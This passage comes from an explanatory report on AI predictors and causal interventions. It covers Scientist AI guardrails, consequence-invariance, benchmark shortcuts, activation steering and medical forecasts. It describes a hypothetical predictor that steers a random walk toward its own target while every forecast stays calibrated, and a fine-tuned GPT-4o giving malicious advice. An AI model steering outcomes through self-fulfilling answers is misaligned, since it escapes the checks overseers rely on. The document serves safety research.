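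As a second check, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking another instance of the Scientist AI whether showing people the answer would cause harm. This check can lead the system to withhold the answer, but not to change it.

### Releasing an answer as an intervention

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues makes the released answer a variable in the causal model, written Q̃(y | x). Its value is either a probability or "no prediction", which means that the system abstains. They require the Predictor to answer queries of the form

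Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q))

which is the probability of y if the system answers q to some question about a, given b. Setting the released answer to "no prediction" gives the forecast for a world without that answer. Because this is an intervention, the Predictor no longer has to explain why the answer is missing, and the flood risk in the power-cut example stays at 0.10.

The rule is that such an intervention changes beliefs about the future but not the past. The past includes the training data, everything that could have caused those data, and the causal models themselves. Released answers always belong to the future. Without this rule, testing a high flood forecast inside the model could count as evidence that the Predictor had seen signs of heavy rain, and the forecast would support itself.

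Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the Predictor this notation with examples from small causal models and with toy situations in which a released forecast affects the outcome. The notation doesn't yet fit inside the paper's formal language, and they leave that to future work.

The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), under two of these interventions: the system releases the answer, or it abstains. It blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold compared with abstaining. With a threshold of 1, it would block an answer that raised the probability of harm from 1% to 5%, which adds 1.65 to the log-odds. It would allow one that raised the probability from 1% to 1.2%, which adds 0.18.

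Abstention is therefore the reference value, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes abstaining is the safer option. Abstaining can also be dangerous, for example when a town relies on flood forecasts, and they say such cases need a separate analysis.

### Answers that remain true after release

The Predictor can work out what would follow from each possible answer, but the surrounding software still has to choose which one to release. Bengio and colleagues want the released answer to satisfy a *consistency condition*:

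q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

q should still be the Predictor's forecast after the Predictor accounts for the effect of releasing q. There may be one such value, several or none. All three cases can occur in the dam example if a rule keeps the gates shut, so that the flood risk is 0.30 without sandbags and 0.15 with a full effort from the crew.

| How the town responds to a forecast of q | Flood risk after releasing q | Risk if nobody sees a forecast | Consistent forecasts |
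|---|---|---|---|
| The crew works harder the higher q is | 0.30 − 0.5q | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The crew turns out only if q is at least 0.20 | 0.30 below 0.20, otherwise 0.15 | 0.30 | None |
| The crew works unless q is at least 0.20, when it flees | 0.15 below 0.20, otherwise 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 and 0.30 |

In the second row, the crew stays home after a low forecast, which makes the forecast too low, and comes out after a high one, which makes it too high. The software can then release 0.20, the value with the smallest discrepancy, since the risk after release is 0.15. In the third row, either forecast would come true, so the choice between them determines how safe the town is. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited rules for these choices, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm.

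They argue that having several consistent answers doesn't make the posterior ambiguous, because each possible release has its own well-defined forecast. The ambiguity arises only when the software picks an answer to release.

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this approach includes the forecast's own influence in the released number, because of the consistency condition. For the company that would have earned 6, the consistent forecast solves q = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6q, which gives 10.5. The company then earns 10.5, which is 4.5 more than it would have earned without the forecast. Treating the answer as an intervention lets the Predictor calculate this influence but doesn't remove it. To remove it, a user would have to ask for the forecast under "no prediction", which is 6.

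### Keeping consequences out of training

An influential answer is more worrying if training rewards the influence. Suppose developers kept whichever version of a predictor made the smallest errors after release. In the company example, a version that forecast 6 would be wrong by 1.8, and one that forecast 10.5 would be exactly right. Repeating this selection would favour predictors that are good at making their forecasts come true.

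Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on what happens when people use the Predictor's answers. The ban covers the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice among saved versions, whether the consequences are real, predicted or desired. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. Developers can also add later observations to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary evidence. The ban applies to the training process, so it may not cover a company that abandons a design because its forecasts were unwelcome, although that would also be selection by consequences.

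One suggested way to comply splits the objective in two:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

The first part trains beliefs about the dataset and its causes, and the second trains forecasts to agree with those beliefs. The *stop-gradient* operator, sg, lets the second part use the beliefs without adjusting them. If a flood forecast disagrees with what the Predictor has learned about rain and gates, training changes only the forecast. Without the operator, training could also reduce the disagreement by changing the Predictor's beliefs about what caused past floods.

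This construction relies on the same mechanisms operating in the past and the future. For people who respond to new rules, like the dam's emergency crew, the shared mechanism has to be how they choose their policies. Bengio and colleagues say they haven't shown whether the construction satisfies the formal version of their requirement.

That formal version, *consequence-invariance*, uses symmetries, which are relabellings of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answer to a question and to its relabelled version. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this property. A partly trained network almost certainly lacks it, so they require only that training treat a network and its relabelled counterpart alike.

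### The random walk

Their main example is a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. Before each step, the system releases a forecast of the probability that the number will go up. The real probability is then set to match the forecast, but it can't go below 1/4 or above 3/4. Any forecast between those limits is therefore correct once released.

A predictor whose goal was to keep the number near 10 could exploit this by forecasting 3/4 whenever the number was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above. The number would take 20 steps on average to reach 10 and would then hover around it. Every forecast would be perfectly calibrated, so checking them against outcomes would reveal nothing wrong.

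Consequence-invariance rules this out. The relevant symmetry swaps up and down throughout the future, including in the released forecasts. A predictor that respects it must satisfy

Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z)

where z is the current position. At 0, the only possible forecast is 1/2. A forecast of 3/4 at 5 requires a forecast of 1/4 at −5, but the predictor aiming for 10 would forecast 3/4 at both. Any pull towards 10 has to come with an equal pull towards −10 on the other side.

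Bengio and colleagues note that the symmetry does not prevent a predictor from steering towards a target that the symmetry leaves in place. A predictor that forecasts 3/4 when the number is below 0, 1/4 when it is above 0 and 1/2 when it is at 0 passes the test, yet steers the number towards 0. With constant forecasts of 1/2, the number would be about 8 away from 0 on average after 100 steps, but with this steering it stays about 1 away. Consequence-invariance would not prevent this steering even if 0 were the harmful outcome.

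More symmetries give more protection. In a second example, the number moves around a ring and starts at a random point, so no position is special, and an invariant predictor can't steer towards any of them. The paper doesn't analyze how many useful symmetries exist in the real world, or how many of them a query can express. The result for the random walk also depends on treating every possible release as equally likely beforehand.

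### The safety bound

Even if training doesn't reward harmful influence, it might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with always abstaining. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

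Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialized Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the exact posterior, and define R_shell as the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If the share were at most one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

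The proof takes a few lines, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the two quantities are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small by assuming that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Their hypothetical example is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot, where harm requires 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users. If each error occurred independently in one Predictor in 100, all 10,000 errors would occur together in one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

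The paper gives this only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent. The real errors could easily share a cause. If a single blind spot, such as failing to recognize one style of manipulation, produced all 10,000 errors, the share of dangerous Predictors could be close to one in 100. According to the paper's appendix, dangerous Predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors coincide with changes to the network that barely affect its loss.

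The argument that C_bad is small relies on the ban on consequence signals. Without such a signal, nothing in training directly favours dangerous Predictors, though training could still favour them by accident. Nobody can compute either quantity in practice. Researchers could refute a claimed value by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

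The theorem also measures danger by the exact posterior's own predictions, so a Predictor can satisfy the bound and still cause harm if the dataset contains too little information to recognize a hazard. The paper further assumes that the exact posterior would be safe behind a guardrail, and it excludes misuse, honest mistakes and interactions between several Predictors.

### The agents that remain

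| Proposal | Variable altered | Operation | Influence left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and O'Rourke, counterfactual oracle | Whether anyone reads the answer | Conditioning on a random erasure | Agents' goals, including efforts to sway the answer beforehand |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Whether AI is present to write the text | Conditioning on observations | Human authors' goals, and whatever would explain the absence of AI |
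| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Whether the answer has any effect | Conditioning on a stipulation in the query | Agents' goals, and whatever would explain the lack of effect |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | The released answer | Intervention | Agents' goals and their reactions to the answer |

None of these designs intervenes on the goals or actions of modeled agents in general, such as people, firms and AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues come closest by trying to replace AI authors with human ones, but they use conditioning to do it. The other designs alter only the predictor's answer or the effects of that answer.

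This is deliberate in the 2026 paper, because the guardrail depends on the Predictor's forecasts of other agents' planning and deception. Whether releasing a flood forecast is safe depends on whether the crew shows up or flees, and a Predictor that held the crew's behaviour fixed would predict the same outcome whether the forecast was released or withheld.

The 2026 requirement covers only interventions on released answers, so a designer who wanted the engineer's answer, the flood risk if a rule keeps the gates shut, would have to add something. Training on examples from small causal models might teach the Predictor to handle do(hold) as well, but the paper doesn't specify this or explain how to find the operator in a learned model. If the user instead wrote "the gates stay shut all season" as ordinary context, the Predictor would condition on it and give the insurer's answer, 0.10, rather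 than the engineer's 0.30.

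## Experiments: can trained models carry out these operations?

In the dam model, each operation takes a few lines of arithmetic. A trained network usually has no labelled variables for that arithmetic, so only experiments can show whether it gets the right answers. Researchers have intervened on trained agents in simulators, asked language models causal questions, and altered the internal activity of running networks. They haven't tested a general predictor of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose, because nobody has built one yet.

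### Intervening on agents in a simulator

A 2020 maze experiment by Déletang and colleagues shows that a record of an agent's behaviour may reveal little. Agent A had learned to follow the floor, while agent B had trained on every combination of floor and reward. The experimenters moved the reward or changed the floor at random, and estimated from 1,000 runs how often each agent went to each side.

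| What the experimenters did | What they measured | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched, with the reward on the left | Agent goes left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Watched, with the reward on the right | Agent goes right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Set the reward to the left | Agent goes left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Set the reward to the right | Agent goes right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Set the floor to the type that marked left | Agent goes left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
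| Set the floor to the type that marked right | Agent goes right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

(The paper's text pairs sand with left and its table pairs grass with left, but the result is the same either way.)

The agents are almost indistinguishable under observation, but they differ in the middle two rows. If an agent ignored the reward completely, its probabilities in those rows would add up to exactly 1, because moving the reward would not change where it went. Agent A's probabilities add up to 1.009 and agent B's to 1.992.

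Other experiments in the same study found similar hidden differences. In one, an agent had to remember a cue from the start of a corridor to know which way to turn at the end. An agent with no internal memory still turned the right way with probability 0.990 after one cue and 0.977 after the other, by keeping to one wall as a reminder. When the experimenters pushed it to the opposite wall halfway along, these probabilities fell to 0.107 and 0.004. An agent with internal memory stayed at 0.996. In another experiment, an agent trained only with rewards in the southern part of a room collected 98.6% of rewards there, but 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north.

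These worlds were tiny grids that the experimenters could rerun at will. The experimenters also chose the variables and drew the causal diagrams, so they, not a trained model, did the causal reasoning. A predictor trained only on records of agent A in its usual mazes would have no basis for predicting 0.536 after someone moved the reward. A simulator can supply the right answers, so it could be a source of training examples and tests.

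*Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) later automated part of the analysis with a program that gives an unfamiliar AI system sequences of instructions to carry out in a simulator and builds a causal model from the results. If a delivery robot has only ever carried blue crates, its records don't show whether the crate has to be blue, but the program can find out by trying another colour. The method requires a fully visible world with no randomness, so it can't be applied to a dam operator with a hidden goal and unpredictable weather.

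### A model that takes its own actions as evidence

A year after the maze experiments, an overlapping group at DeepMind studied what goes wrong when a model trained to predict an agent has to act in that agent's place (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021). *Shaking the foundations* starts with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert, but the records don't show what the expert knew.

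The model works well as a predictor. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2 of containing a prize. Once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts with certainty that the box contains a prize.

Now the model chooses a box itself by sampling from its prediction of the expert, so it picks each box half the time. If it conditions on its own choice, the calculation is the same as before and it again predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. The real chance is 1/2. Treating the choice as an intervention gives the right answer, because the choice then says nothing about where the prize is:

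P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call the error a *self-delusion*. The dam example draws the same distinction between the insurer and the engineer. The expert's choice is evidence about the boxes, just as shut gates are evidence of a dry season, but only if the person choosing has the relevant knowledge.

The error grows when a model acts repeatedly. A second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. A model of this expert has to play 20 rounds without knowing which machine is best.

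Suppose the model happens to play machine 3 first and wins nothing. If it conditions on its own move as though the expert had made it, the probability that machine 3 is best rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the loss then lowers it only to 1/3, which is still higher than before the play. Each play multiplies the odds for machine 3 over any one other machine by 6, and each loss divides them by 3, so the odds double with every losing play, even if the machine never pays. If the model instead treats its move as an intervention, only the loss counts as evidence, and the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.05 / 0.65, or about 0.08.

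Ortega and colleagues show three runs of each version. With conditioning, one run settled on machine 3, which it played 19 times out of 20, another mostly played machine 2, and only the remaining run found the best machine. With intervention, all three runs played the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds.

The six runs only illustrate the error, and the designers supplied the model's probabilities, so no network had to learn them. But the error follows from the mathematics, so more data or a larger network would not remove it. It matters less when the observations already reveal what the expert knew. When they don't, a language model that reads its own earlier sentences as if an informed person had written them can come to treat its guesses as facts. The same can happen when a model's text is included in the training data for a later model.

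In their proposed remedy, *counterfactual teaching*, the network predicts the expert's action at each step and then takes its own action. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the network's score depends on the probability it gave to that. After such training, the network treats its past actions as interventions. However, the method requires an expert throughout training. With recordings alone, it fails as soon as the network does something the recorded expert didn't, because the recording can't show what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem.

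Reinforcement learning also avoids the delusion, because it treats actions as choices made from outside the model of the world. Developers now commonly use it in the later stages of training language models. For Scientist AI, the 2026 requirement that the Predictor treat its released answers as interventions guards against the same error. The problem with recordings suggests that ordinary text alone would not teach the Predictor to do this, which is a reason to add examples from small causal models, as Bengio and colleagues plan.

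### Answering causal questions in words

CLadder (2023) is the usual test of whether language models can tell conditioning from intervention. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes it as a set of about 10,000 questions on association, intervention and counterfactuals. A program generates causal diagrams and probabilities, computes the right answers, and turns each problem into a short story with a yes-or-no question, so guessing would score about 50%.

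The first results were poor. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) gives GPT-4's original score as 62.0% of all questions correct. A prompt that led the model through the steps of causal inference raised its accuracy from 63.0% to 83.4% on questions of association, but only from 62.8% to 67.5% on questions of intervention.

Scores have since risen a lot. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's program. GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% of them correctly when it could reason before answering, and 81.4% when it couldn't. But Clarke and colleagues argue that such scores probably come from patterns in how the program writes questions.

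Many of the questions about intervention give several probabilities and ask whether do(Y = 1) makes an outcome more likely. Comparing the first two numbers nearly always gives the right answer. In the dam example, this shortcut would not reveal the danger of holding water, because the records show equal flood risks for shut and open gates.

To test how well a model could score using shortcuts, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on features such as question length and the presence of certain words. The classifier can't reason about causes, but it scored 86.8%. Fine-tuning on 16,000 CLadder questions also raised the scores of four language models above 94%, including one with 3 billion parameters.

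The next tests removed information needed to answer the questions. Without the causal diagram and background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

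This is strong evidence that a high CLadder score doesn't establish causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that the best models do none. A model could use general knowledge of a story's subject to guess the answer, and so beat chance on an incomplete question without having memorized CLadder's patterns. The shortcut explanation also fits poorly with the scores for separate kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
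|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Two causes that look related only among selected cases | 100% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Counterfactuals in stories without chance | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All questions | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

On counterfactuals, the forest did no better than guessing, while both language models were right more than 90% of the time. On the questions about selected cases, where the wording alone determines the answer, the forest answered every one correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol missed nearly a third. This mismatch suggests that the language models don't rely mainly on the forest's shortcuts, though they could still rely on patterns that its features don't capture.

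Clarke and colleagues also tested commercial models on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions, and every model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. They conclude that skill on CLadder doesn't transfer. But the prompt asked for one-word answers, and GPT-3.5, an early model, did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, so the prompt or the test may be partly responsible for the scores near 50%. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so that test also seems to contain patterns that a classifier can exploit.

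### Questions about people's decisions

CLadder leaves out most of what a predictor would have to do. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that such tests supply all the necessary information in the question. Someone asking about the dam would rarely give the share of profit-seekers or the chance of a flood behind shut gates. A predictor would have to work these out itself, along with how the emergency crew would respond to a new rule. The same paper mentions EconCausal, a test in which models judge whether a given change in economics or finance raises or lowers an outcome. Those outcomes usually depend on people's decisions, but predicting a direction is easier than giving a probability.

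Open questions about history and society are closer still to these operations. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Of these, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history, institutions and society, and 28 mix the two. Another language model, GPT-5.4, gave each answer two scores. The process score is the share of the answer's causal links that the answer itself states and supports. The rubric score measures whether the answer keeps to the premise, covers the important mechanisms and expresses uncertainty.

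GPT-5.5 did best, averaging 64.62% across the two scores. Its process score was 72.77% on science and technology but 57.38% on history and society. All six models had lower process scores on history and society, by 8 to 16 points. The gap in rubric scores was smaller, at 2 to 5 points. So the models covered nearly as much material on questions about people, but gave less support for the links between one event and the next.

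Neither score measures whether an answer is true, since nobody can observe a world without smartphones. An answer with well-supported links could still get people's reactions wrong. The judge also came from the same company as the winning model, which may have helped that model.

No published test appears to cover the case that matters most for removing an agent's influence, in which the variables are people's decisions and the right answers to do() questions are known. A test based on the dam example might describe the operators, the seasons and the floods, then ask the insurer's question and the engineer's question about the same gates. A model that answered 0.10 to both would be conditioning when it should intervene. A harder version would replace the numbers with records from a simulated dam, where the experimenters could check each answer by setting the gates.

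### Suppressing a character inside the network

Some researchers have skipped the question and changed the network directly. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every word or part of a word. Some directions in the space of these numbers correspond to traits of character. If v is such a direction and h is the current activation, one can add a multiple of it:

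h′ = h + αv

In this method, called *steering*, a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) use steering for traits described in words. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the vector is the difference between the average activations of two contrasting groups of responses. The vector lets developers monitor a trait, or suppress one that training introduced by accident, without retraining the model.

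In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied a more serious change of character. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow field, and it then gave malicious answers in others. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, it suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. To find the cause, they used a second network to break the model's activations down into 2.1 million components, and looked for those that had become more active. One component, which they call the "toxic persona", controlled the malicious behaviour most strongly. Steering away from it suppressed the behaviour in the retrained models, and steering towards it produced similar behaviour in the original GPT-4o.

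The suppression may have made answers less accurate. The researchers chose the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to at most 10%, but a coherent answer can still be wrong. Their tests of strengthening components instead show that character and accuracy can be linked. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening a component for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors.

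A successor, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), works on the model's usual character as a whole. The researchers had three open models play up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. They subtracted the average activation across roles from the average when the model answered as itself. A model's position along the resulting direction measures how close it is to its default character, a helpful assistant. Long conversations with distressed users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move models away from this character, and sometimes led to harmful replies.

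Instead of steering all the time, Lu and colleagues propose *activation capping*, which acts only when the activation falls below a threshold τ along the axis. For a direction v of length 1,

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v) · v

Capping reportedly reduced harmful or bizarre replies without degrading the models' capabilities. However, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages.

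### Why changing an activation is not do()

Setting an activation intervenes on the network's computation, while the engineer's do(hold) intervenes in the world that the network models. The two would match only if the activation represented the operator's goal and nothing else, and the rest of the network used it the way the dam model uses G.

The trait may instead belong to the character that the model has taken on. If a designer suppresses greed in a language model and asks about the flood risk, the answer may sound more public-spirited but still assume an operator who holds the water for profit. The experiments above measured how a model's own replies changed, so they would not show whether its forecasts of other people had changed too.

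The model's own character and its representations of other people also seem to share components. The toxic persona component is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. In the one model for which Lu and colleagues could compare versions, the main directions separating characters were nearly the same before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant. A predictor probably needs these components to predict what a dishonest person will do, so suppressing them could make it worse at forecasting the behaviour that a guardrail has to catch.

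Steering may also affect factual knowledge. In the steering experiments, researchers added the vector at every position in the text, which in a question about the dam would include the operator's report that the season is dry. If suppressing greed made the network treat the operator as protective throughout, it would also treat the report as reliable.

Steering also doesn't specify a reference value. Subtracting greed doesn't determine whether the new operator protects the town, flips a coin or leaves the gates alone. The researchers chose the steering strength by how coherent the output remained.

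To tell these effects apart, an experimenter could give a model the numbers for the dam and a "dry" report, suppress the profit motive, and ask for the probability of a flood. If the change affects only the wording, the answer stays at 0.10. If it makes the model treat the report as reliable, the answer falls to 0. The answer is 0.017 only if the change replaces the operator's future goal with protection and affects nothing else. No published experiment on persona representations appears to have made this comparison.

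## Observations: forecasts in medicine and epidemics with human decisions held fixed

Forecasters in medicine and epidemiology already remove the influence of human decisions from their predictions without altering the inside of a network. Their task is easier than a general predictor's because they know whose decisions matter and often have records of them. Their experience shows how much data the operations need and what goes wrong when people use a forecast that answers a different question from theirs.

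### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a program that learned readable rules found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which more than offset the extra danger from asthma. If a hospital had sent asthmatics home because of the prediction, they would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

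According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors gave this explanation but said only that it was probably right. Caruana (2017) added in a talk that asthmatics often seek care sooner, so the patients' own decisions may also have contributed.

The project's neural networks were more accurate than its rules, but the researchers judged them too risky to use because nobody could check what else they had learned. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to one of the project's datasets, in which 1,542 of 14,199 patients had died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons.

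An expert can correct such a model by hand, for example by making asthma raise the predicted risk. This removes a dangerous prediction, but the new number is the expert's estimate of the risk without intensive care. Caruana (2022) calls the uncorrected model a good one for health insurers, who pay for patients as doctors actually treat them.

### Usual care and no treatment

Suppose that asthmatics with pneumonia divide equally into mild and severe cases, with these invented figures:

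| Type of case | Chance of getting intensive care | Risk of death with it | Risk of death without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Severe | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The *risk under usual care* averages over the doctors' choices. It is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036 for mild cases and 0.12 for severe ones, or 0.078 overall. This is below the 0.11 death rate among all the patients in the real dataset, so asthma looks protective. The *untreated risk*, P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)), is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30. Conditioning on no intensive care instead gives 0.18, because the asthmatics from whom doctors withheld it were mostly mild cases.

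Someone planning hospital beds or setting premiums needs to know the risk under usual care. That figure stays valid only while doctors keep treating patients the same way, an assumption that *From algorithms to action* (2024) identifies in outcome prediction models generally. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know the risk without treatment instead.

van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, show how easily people can confuse the two. QRISK3, a tool that predicts a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, was built from records of people who were not taking statins at the start. Some of them began taking statins later, and the tool's developers ignored this. Its predictions therefore include the benefit of those statins. A doctor who reads one as the risk without statins will underestimate the danger and may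 prescribe too few.

van Geloven and colleagues then calculated several risks from the records of 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, of whom 749 later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old starting hemodialysis, the ten-year figures were:

| Question | Treatment of transplants | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the patient die? | As available in recent years | About 43% |
| Would the patient die if nobody received a transplant? | Set to never | 59–62% |
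| Will the patient die before receiving a transplant? | As available in recent years | About 34% |
| Will the patient be alive without having had a transplant? | As available in recent years | 5% |

A patient could reasonably ask any of these questions, but published models often leave it unclear which one they answer. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models of death on dialysis. Five stopped following patients at transplantation, which implies a world without transplants, but none of those five papers explained this. Three counted deaths after transplantation, three excluded patients who later had a transplant, and the papers for the other five didn't mention how they handled transplants.

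### What the untreated risk needs from the data

Van Geloven and colleagues require three assumptions to estimate the untreated risk from ordinary records. One is *exchangeability*, which means that the records include enough of the reasons for treatment that also affect the outcome. In the pneumonia example, an analyst who can't see how severe each case was will find only the misleading 0.18.

If the records include severity, the analyst can correct for it by weighting. Suppose there are 1,000 mild and 1,000 severe cases. Doctors leave 200 of the mild cases untreated, and 20 of those patients die. They leave 50 of the severe cases untreated, and 25 die. Each untreated mild patient counts as five mild patients, and each untreated severe patient counts as 20 severe ones. The weighted number of deaths is 20 × 5 + 25 × 20 = 600 out of 2,000, which gives the correct risk of 0.30, but 500 of those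 600 deaths come from the 50 untreated severe patients.

The dam's records lacked *positivity* for releases in dry seasons. Here, positivity requires the records to include some untreated patients of every kind. If doctors sent every severe case to intensive care, the untreated risk could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55.

*Consistency* means that an untreated patient would fare the same in the imagined world, where no treatment is available, as in the real one. Consistency fails if people take fewer risks once they know they can't be treated, just as the town's emergency crew reacts to a new rule for the gates.

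The dialysis estimate of 59–62% comes from four methods, two of which used weights based on other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium. Their close agreement suggests that the estimate depends little on the choice of method, but it doesn't test exchangeability. If transplant teams favoured fitter patients for reasons missing from the records, the patients who stayed on dialysis would be frailer, and all four methods could overestimate the risk without transplants.

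A randomized trial physically carries out the intervention by replacing the doctor's decision with a coin toss, so treatment no longer depends on severity. In the pneumonia example, the death rate in a large trial would be 0.30 in the untreated half and 0.06 in the treated half, even if nobody recorded severity. About 24 more patients would therefore die for every 100 denied intensive care. Caruana and colleagues note that randomizing care to obtain unbiased data is usually unethical.

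Forecasters can sometimes instead use the results of an existing trial to adjust for treatment that patients start after the prediction. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) discusses a method for this. For example, suppose the risk under usual care is 9%, with 40% of patients starting a drug right after the prediction, and a trial found that the drug cuts risk by a quarter. If the patients who take it are otherwise typical, the untreated risk u satisfies 0.6u + 0.4 × 0.75u = 0.09, so u is 10%.

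### Accurate predictions that lead to harm

A patient's risk without treatment doesn't show whether treatment would help. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (2025) explains that estimating a treatment's effect requires comparing predictions with and without it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a hospital relying on a usual-care prediction instead can harm patients even when the prediction is accurate.

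In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it uses a model to predict survival and reserves the treatment for those predicted to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most.

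Suppose half the tumours are of each kind, and that the chances of surviving six months are:

| Tumour | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fast-growing | 0.40 | 0.20 |

When everyone received radiotherapy, half of all patients survived. Under the new policy, only 40% do. Yet the model now seems better at telling patients apart. Its AUC, a standard measure of the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the hospital has widened the survival gap between the groups.

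van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is not a freak case. In a simple setting where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model adds one two-valued feature, treating only patients with a good predicted outcome never lowers the AUC if the treatment helps every group. The reverse can also happen. If doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and give them an effective treatment that nobody received before, fewer of them die and the AUC falls, even though the model has done its job.

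Checking the predicted probabilities would at first expose the radiotherapy problem, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But if the hospital then retrains the model on new records, it will predict 20%, pass the check and support the same policy. Its forecast is now self-consistent, but patients still miss a treatment that would help them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model whose probabilities are accurate both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, so it was no use for deciding treatment.

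Following a prediction can also prevent a hospital from collecting the data needed to correct it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) considers a hospital that denies ECMO, a treatment that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. This policy violates positivity, the condition that every type of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment, so if ECMO improves, the hospital won't learn that these patients could now benefit.

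Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, say some researchers overstate the case when they conclude that any prediction model without causal content is futile or harmful. Such models are meant to predict an outcome, not to determine whether changing a risk factor would change it. They are right that a prediction that assumes usual care can be a good forecast, but it becomes dangerous when someone uses it to choose the treatment it assumes.

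### Report 9 and the deaths that could not test it

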